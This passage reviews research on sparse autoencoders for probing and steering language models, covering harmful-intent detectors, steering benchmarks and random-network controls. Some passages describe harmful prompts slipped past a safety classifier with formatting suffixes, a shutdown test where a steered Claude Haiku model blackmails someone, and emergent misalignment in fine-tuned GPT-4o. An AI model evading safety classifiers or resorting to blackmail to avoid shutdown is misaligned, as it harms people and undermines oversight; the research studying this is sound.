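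Kantamneni and colleagues also questioned the dense probe that Bricken and colleagues had used for comparison, which took the maximum of each raw dimension over the tokens. Taking a maximum makes sense for latents, since a high value on any token means that a concept appeared there, but it makes less sense for raw dimensions, which usually have no meaning individually.

For example, suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, −1), and a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first token scores 3 for the concept. But taking the maximum of each dimension across the two tokens gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so pooling loses the first token's evidence for the concept.

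A fairer dense method learns which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained attention probes, which have one vector q for weighting the tokens and another, v, for classifying them:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …, where the weights a are the softmax of q·h₁, q·h₂, …

Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that this sort of pooling might help both methods. The table shows how often SAE probes won.

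| SAE probes allowed | Dense methods allowed | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent benefit of max-pooled SAEs therefore came from reading the whole prompt, which dense probes can do too. But the percentages are based on few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. They could not test the bioweapons data, so Bricken and colleagues' result could be one of the real exceptions.

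### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested their probes on a single safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and also settled on layer 20.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. To make the task harder, jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, were added to some harmful requests. Some harmful-looking prompts were also made innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set used other datasets, other jailbreaks and other innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

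The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE latent was much worse and could not even fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same sources, but did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

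DeepMind's researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data. They had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chats worked no better than fine-tuning.

Another experiment removed the limit on the number of latents. An SAE reconstructs an activation as b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, so a linear probe w on the reconstruction computes

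w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

This is a weighted sum of all the latents. If it does worse than a probe on the original activation, the SAE has lost something useful. The table gives the loss in AUC.

| | Training data | Test data from the same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 from an AUC of 0.999 is large. The dense probe ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions got about 1 in 20 wrong. Fine-tuning recovered about a fifth of this loss, compared with about half of the gap for the sparse probes, so it may have done more to concentrate the concept in fewer latents than to restore missing information.

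According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that their team would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They said their probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, as well as known faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and latents with unexplained gaps. The few successes against good baselines seemed niche or contrived to them. They planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among others, but thought the field had probably over-invested in them.

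The DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and the main experiments in both used layer 20 of a Gemma 2 9B model with SAEs from the same DeepMind collection. This makes the repetition on Llama 3.1 8B important, because it used a different model and another group's SAEs.

### Is harmful intent a basic concept?

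Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap and guess that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model. The labels may combine many concepts, or reflect the values of whoever wrote them. If prompts were harmful for 50 equally common reasons, each with its own perfect latent, an SAE probe limited to 20 latents would have a latent for at most 40% of the harmful prompts, while a dense probe could add up all 50 directions.

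Sam Marks had worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an earlier study that used SAE latents to remove bias from a classifier. In a discussion of the DeepMind post, he said he expected that even a perfect SAE might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Nanda replied that he would have been happy if the SAEs had come a close second. He took a large gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one or because the SAEs were poor.

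Marks's objection is a good one against the sparse probes, but it does not explain the loss on reconstructions, because the probe trained on those could use every latent. With a perfect SAE, that probe would have lost nothing, no matter how many concepts harmful intent combines.

### What the SAE leaves out

The reconstruction loss shows that the SAE drops or distorts something that matters on unfamiliar prompts. A direction missing from the dictionary would have this effect. Kantamneni and colleagues found, however, that varying the number of latents from about 16,000 to a million made little difference, which suggests that the dictionary was not simply too small. SAEs with more latents active at once did better. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, saw a similar pattern in spam detection on Gemma 2 9B. An SAE with 262,000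 latents did worse than one with 16,000, but it also had fewer latents active at once, 259 compared with 408. Both results suggest that sparsity itself discards information.

Another way to look for missing information is to probe the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Where the latents did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues found that adding the residual closed the gap. The residual alone did about as well as the raw activations or the combination. They suggest that the penalty used to train their SAE makes every latent slightly too weak, which leaves a trace of each concept in the residual. If so, finding a concept in the residual does not prove that the SAE lacks it.

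### Shortcuts have latents too

A sparse probe selects latents that separate the training classes, so if a question mark or an email header has its own clean latent, the probe will select it as readily as one for the true signal. This undermines another assumption behind the original hope, that sparse probes would tend to select latents for the true signal.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for detecting malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 17 and tested on the one held out. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 in the held-out test, where a probe on SAE latents scored 0.838.

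To identify shortcuts, Fomin compared each latent's coefficient in the full classifier with its coefficient when a dataset was missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (coefficient without that dataset) / (coefficient with all of them)

A retention near 1 means a latent's role does not depend on any one dataset. A value near 0 means the role disappears with some dataset, and a negative value means it reverses. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts, depending on the model. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the latents, compared with 89% from raw activations. Researchers had hoped that sparse probes would ignore the source of the data.

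Dense probes also lost 0.084 on the held-out datasets. The near-perfect score for harmful intent came after Smith and colleagues cleaned their training data, and it may not be typical.

### The wrong layer?

A model might represent a concept with one or two clean features at one layer and spread it over many at another. Probing a layer where the concept is spread out would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one, because the dense probe can still combine many weak signals. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the dense methods did best there, and this choice may have favored those methods in the comparison.

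Fomin took his latents from layer 27 but his main dense probe from layer 31. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, since a dense probe was slightly more accurate on the missing datasets at layer 27 (82.3%) than at layer 31 (81.8%). But he could not test latents from layer 31, because layer 27 was the deepest layer with a ready-made SAE for this model.

A fair test would include SAEs at every layer and use validation data to choose the layer separately for each method and task. If the gap disappeared, the choice of layer would have been the cause. If it remained, the next step would be to compare a sparse probe, a probe on all the latents and a dense probe at the best layer. If only the sparse probe fell behind, the concept would probably be a mixture of many others. If the probe on all the latents fell behind, the SAE would be the likely cause.

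### Data with known concepts

Researchers choose the basic concepts in artificial data, so they can rule out the first explanation by design. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built activations from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some could occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". There are no layers to choose between, and each concept is known to be a direction.

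Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs probed poorly on their benchmark, as Kantamneni and colleagues had also found, and that no SAE design they tested was perfect. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to cover every concept, but missing concepts don't lower the score on one of the benchmark's measures, which rates each latent as a detector of the concept it matches best.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used artificial data to find out which part of an SAE fails. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a dictionary of directions. The researchers tested on new combinations of familiar concepts. In the simplest case, the training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test data pair the first with the third. A classifier for the first concept can do well in training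 by relying on the second, but this shortcut fails on the test data.

They compared the SAE encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each input. With the true dictionary, FISTA gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations across the full range from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary, it did barely better than the SAE's encoder. The main problem was therefore the SAE's dictionary, whose directions were often far from the true ones.

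They also let FISTA learn its own dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. A decomposition into sparse concepts can generalise better than a dense probe, as people had originally hoped, if the dictionary is good enough. With thousands of concepts, FISTA's dictionary also became inaccurate, and it did worse than the probe.

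Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tried the methods on eight text-classification tasks with real language models. The table gives the average accuracy.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| FISTA with its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the SAE did worse than the linear probe on seven of the eight tasks. FISTA beat the probe by less than 0.2 points in both models. All the test texts resembled the training texts. Nobody has yet shown that the large advantage on new combinations carries over to a language model, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from the training text.

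Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents so that the smallest group learns the most general concepts. It was the best design in the artificial data, even though it reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs show the same pattern on language models, so a design that reconstructs activations better will not necessarily have better latents.

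### Finding flaws in datasets

All three early studies found SAEs useful for inspecting training data. In the DeepMind study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the dense probe's excellent score.

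Bricken and colleagues found an SAE latent for instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics for headings, which their SAE classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They attached three suffixes of this kind to each of 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 altered prompts passed as harmless, and the suffixes worked against the dense classifier as well as the SAE one. Suffixes based on the most important raw dimensions, mostly polite thanks, were far less effective.

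Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. To look for this flaw without an SAE, they ran their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The probe was also most active on punctuation.

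They had the same experience with CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to identify ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical, but so did logistic regression. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

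SAEs were still more convenient, since labels for their latents were already available online. They may also reveal several flaws at once, whereas the examples that activate a dense probe most strongly tend to show only the most important one. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they think simpler methods could have worked with more time.

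Bricken and colleagues tried to fix this flaw by removing the latent for academic formatting and retraining the classifier, but it then did worse on most of the synthetic test sets, probably because those sets contained the same spurious correlation. Marks considers letting a person decide which latents a classifier may rely on a fairer test of interpretability than sparse probing. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Researchers can remove its reliance on gender by deleting the relevant latents, without any data labelled for gender. He accepts that a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, also did well on this task.

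Some people may also accept a lower score for a classifier they can interpret. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity detector from latents that are active much more often on toxic text, and users can trace each warning to particular latents, a layer and a token.

### When there are no labels

Supporters of SAEs often value them for finding things nobody thought to look for, which a comparison on labelled data cannot measure. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda said that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, though he was unsure whether that should be the field's main focus.

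*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested one task of this kind. Its detectors learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. For one detector, CVDD, replacing the activations with SAE latents raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAE probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or covariate shift, although the paper describes these as exceptions in which they found that SAE probes win. The improvement in CVDD doesn't contradict their result, because it applies when no unsafe examples have been collected yet, and an ordinary linear probe cannot be trained without examples of both classes.

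## Steering tests and random baselines for sparse-autoencoder features, from 2025

The probing tests measured how well SAE latents detect a concept. Other researchers have asked whether a latent that detects a concept also controls it. If it does, raising the value of a latent that is active on texts about baseball should make the model write about baseball. The best-known success came in 2024, when Anthropic researchers raised the value of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began to bring up the bridge in its answers. A single case doesn't show how often steering works, or whether a simpler method would work better.

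### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with its alternatives on a large scale. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were the published labels of SAE latents, such as "programming code contains syntactic errors". For the methods that need examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones.

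To test steering, they took ten everyday instructions per concept and steered the model while it answered. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

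A zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, although the ordinary average of its parts would be 1.33.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The AUC column shows how well each method detected the same concepts in text. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. A difference-of-means direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction by training it jointly to detect and produce the concept.

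| Method | Steering score | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Two other fine-tuning methods scored 0.741 and 0.676, but the second score is for the smaller model only. Difference of means beat the SAE less often than you would expect from the averages. Wu and colleagues report that it won on 59% of concepts in their table and 62% in their text.

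The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, possibly because a probe's direction also has to cancel noise. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is unrelated noise that averages zero. The probe (1, −1) recovers s exactly, but the concept lies along (1, 0), the direction that difference of means finds. Steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. An SAE latent avoids this problem because it has one direction for detecting and a separate one, d, for writing.

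Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept raised the SAE's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. Better detection did not improve steering for either SAEs or probes.

Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the SAE's low score. A language model wrote the labels from texts that activate each latent, and such labels tend to name particular words and miss abstract concepts. A wrong label lowers only the SAE's score, because the other methods learn from examples of whatever the label describes.

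### Latents that respond and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed poor steering results to the choice of latents. They gave each latent two scores, based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output weights. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the highest-ranked of the 20 rose in rank and probability.

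A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

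Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and almost no output score, while in the last third the reverse was true. The few with high scores on both were often poor for steering. One of these, whose top token was "contact", made the model write "lenses". A label based on activating texts can therefore describe a latent's input accurately but its effect on the output poorly.

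Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench's concepts for the 9B model and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
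| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it comes from rerunning the benchmark. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise came before they applied any filter. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might be responsible. A score from one run can't safely be compared with one from another, and they did not rerun ReFT-r1 or LoRA. They also report reaching 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure is relative to LoRA, and relative to ReFT-r1, which scored higher, it is 86.7%.

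The filter also drops a concept from the score when its latent steers badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent didn't pass. The within-run comparison is still good evidence for the main claim, since filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20. Filtering out random latents instead made no significant difference in the paper's other experiments.

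### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where people tag their own questions. For each latent and tag, they checked whether the share of tokens on which the latent was active predicted which posts had the tag. They scored the match with an adjusted F1:

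F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The weight w corrects for how common a tag is. With their settings, a false alarm for a tag on 5% of posts counts about 53 times as much as a miss. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

On several forums, these latents scored about as well at steering Gemma 2 9B as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, although the gap mostly closed on the part of the score for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

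Jørgensen and Hansen set a separate strength for each latent and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues say in AxBench that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this difference may not exist. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose more carefully, comparing 20 strengths on 20 instructions with repeated cross-validation. A choice based on five instructions, as in AxBench, is more likely to produce a poor strength.

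Their selection of latents probably matters more. In AxBench, every method had to produce concepts chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that had a well-matched latent, so they showed that some latents steer well, not that a latent exists for any concept a user might want. The new concepts also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its old score, which came from other concepts and slightly different layers. Calling the result "close to LoRA" therefore overstates what the experiment can show.

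In a further comparison that avoids these problems, they put the original labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents, back on the latents they had selected and compared these with randomly chosen latents. The selected latents steered better, even when they were chosen without the output score. A close match between a latent's activity and people's tags therefore did predict how well it steered, to some extent. Their random latents also scored about as low as AxBench had reported, so the higher unfiltered score that Arad and colleagues found may be specific to that run.

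### Do better explanations mean better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the link between interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs spanning three models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it, and they measured steering with the AxBench score.

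The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 latents active at once, and −0.22 among those with about 520.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them raised or lowered the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. Steering improved by 53% on average over selection by output score, and its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The 53% may be somewhat too high, because they tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

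The correlation Wang and colleagues found is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's result because it compares whole SAEs. Within one SAE, the latents that match a human tag could still be better for steering. The two studies also measured interpretability differently. Wang and colleagues accepted any description a language model could use to predict a latent's activity, so a latent that responds to a common punctuation mark would score well. Jørgensen and Hansen required a latent to match a topic people had chosen.

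Rankings of latents remain unreliable even when researchers design them for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), some sets of latents did better when half came at random from lower in the ranking than when all came from the top.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) gave a reason why similar features can have different effects. They studied two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. Suppressing the second did change the answer when they asked for the hex code of green. A failed steering test on one prompt therefore doesn't show that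 a feature is inert.

The two features differed in which later features they connect to. Goel and colleagues measured these connections by multiplying weights and accounting for how often both features in a pair are active together. The inert-looking feature connected to features for colour codes, and the other connected to features for naming colours. They then made ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. The scores run from 0, if the right feature always comes first, to 1, if it always comes last.

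| What Opus knew about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the texts that people normally use to label features were almost useless for this task. The researchers had chosen groups whose texts looked alike, which makes the task harder than usual, and ten groups is a small sample. The connections did help, and because they come from weights and ordinary activity, not from steering, the result is a modest case of agreement between different methods.

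Researchers also tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 faces shutdown and can blackmail someone. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail. Since 2025, researchers have run similar steering tests on features for misaligned personas.

### Looking for a causal variable

A steering score depends on how a judge rates free text. Patching is a stricter test, because researchers can specify which answer should change and which should stay the same.

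Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the continent without changing the country. They learned which latents to patch in each of four published SAEs and did the same with neurons (the individual coordinates of the activation). They compared both with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method Makelov and colleagues had criticised, which uses gradients to search for directions. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

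Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, reached the same conclusion using a wider benchmark of four tasks and five models. DAS was best at locating causal variables, and SAE latents were no better than neurons. In a separate part of the benchmark on finding circuits, methods that estimate each connection's effect or learn which connections to keep performed best.

It is unsurprising that SAEs did worse than DAS, because DAS trains on labelled examples to produce the kind of change the benchmark measures, while an SAE trains only to reconstruct activations. It is stronger evidence against SAEs that they did only about as well as neurons, because researchers built them on the view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. However, the two studies are not independent, because Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, worked on both, as well as on AxBench.

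The benchmark became a competition later in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that used nonlinear functions located causal variables substantially better. This could mean that networks don't store these variables along straight directions, which would count against the linear representation hypothesis. It could also be because a more flexible search has more ways of producing the desired change without finding anything the network uses.

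### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds the network's own features, retraining it should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. They found that features depended on the seed in three language models and with several SAE designs.

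They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The other 70% could still be meaningful. One SAE might divide texts about dogs by breed and another by whether the dog is a pet or a working animal, and both sets of latents could be easy to name. Either set might also be good for steering, since a direction can change the output without being one of the network's basic units. But one latent from one run isn't enough to show that the model itself has a particular feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

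TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input, depended more on the random seed than an older design that uses ReLU with a penalty on activity. The difference remained when Paulo and Belrose compared equally sparse SAEs.

### Random networks

A stricter control is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained latents that seemed interpretable. They first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed it to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which presents the result as a flaw in the metrics.

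A random transformer still gives each word its own vector, so its activations on "Monday" resemble one another, and an SAE can learn a latent for "Monday" from them. The explanation "active on the word Monday" would be accurate, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such findings to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar artefact with a randomly initialised language model, where a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. They also collect earlier reports that circuit discovery and the kind of causal search that DAS performs gave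 plausible explanations of random networks, so the problem is not limited to SAEs.

They propose running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights, as a null hypothesis, and counting only what exceeds that result. They consider exceeding this baseline a very low bar. For probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

Some earlier SAE results are much better than the random-network baseline. For example, SAEs trained on Othello-GPT recovered most of the board, while those trained on a random network recovered almost none of it. Explanation scores can be high for both trained and random networks because a label such as "Monday" needs no computation, whereas a network has to compute the board from the moves.

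### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 planted features in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

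TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. Two such SAEs would agree on nearly every latent regardless of seed, but Paulo and Belrose saw the opposite in Llama. Real activations are evidently harder than this artificial data, and Korznikov and colleagues also say that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to language models.

To test on real activations, they trained three restricted SAEs. The first kept its decoder, which sets the direction each latent writes, frozen at random values. The second let each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept its encoder frozen at random values, which largely fixes in advance what each latent responds to. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

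| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing score came from patching latents from "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Automatic explanations predicted the latents' activity about as well with nearly fixed directions (0.88) as after full training (0.90).

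Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found real features. The conclusion about the tests is fair, but "match" is too strong. Their summary uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on all of them. Across all the models and layers they tried, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three seeds.

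The best-performing baseline is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. Korznikov and colleagues prove that these latents are very unlikely to be able to align exactly with a given feature, but the latents could still align substantially with one. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.681. This is better evidence for their case, although the tighter limit still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a learned direction.

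Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving the language alone. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance yet scored 0.485. The fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 in that model, so the results were close mostly because no SAE did well on the test. In the Gemma layer in the table, the SAE with fixed directions scored barely above 0.5, and the fully trained one scored well above it.

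### What the controls leave of automatic explanations

Before these controls, researchers often treated a good automatic explanation of a latent as agreement between two methods, the SAE and the language model that wrote the explanation. The two do agree, but both may be detecting patterns in the text. Suppose such explanations succeed for 90% of latents that correspond to something the network uses and for 85% of latents that don't. A good explanation would then raise the odds that a latent corresponds to something the network uses by only about 6%.

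The controls do less to weaken claims that rest on other evidence. For instance, Kissane and colleagues used their latents to form a hypothesis about induction heads, then confirmed it by measuring attention directly. The explanation scores are also somewhat informative, since only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 when Korznikov and colleagues held the encoder fixed. Guessing would give 0.5.

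Defenders of SAEs have also argued that latents may work in groups, so testing them one at a time misses what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents individually, and that the baselines stay within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs when a probe can use five latents. But in the table above, the gap to the best baseline grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. In one caption, they interpret the larger gaps as a sign that learned latents combine better. The objection has some force, though it would not justify labeling latents individually.

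Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such, and they recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it. Jørgensen and Hansen propose checking labels by steering, since a label that correctly predicts what the model will write is unlikely to be an accident of the texts used to choose it. The two proposals are compatible, but the four tests that Korznikov and colleagues ran did not include steering of free text. Running the Stack Exchange procedure on their restricted SAEs would show how much of the steering success depends on directions the SAE has learned.

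## Misaligned personas and hidden objectives, from 2025

Most of the steering tests concerned topics or words. Researchers have since applied the same methods to dispositions, or how a model tends to behave on any topic. Much of this work is about emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

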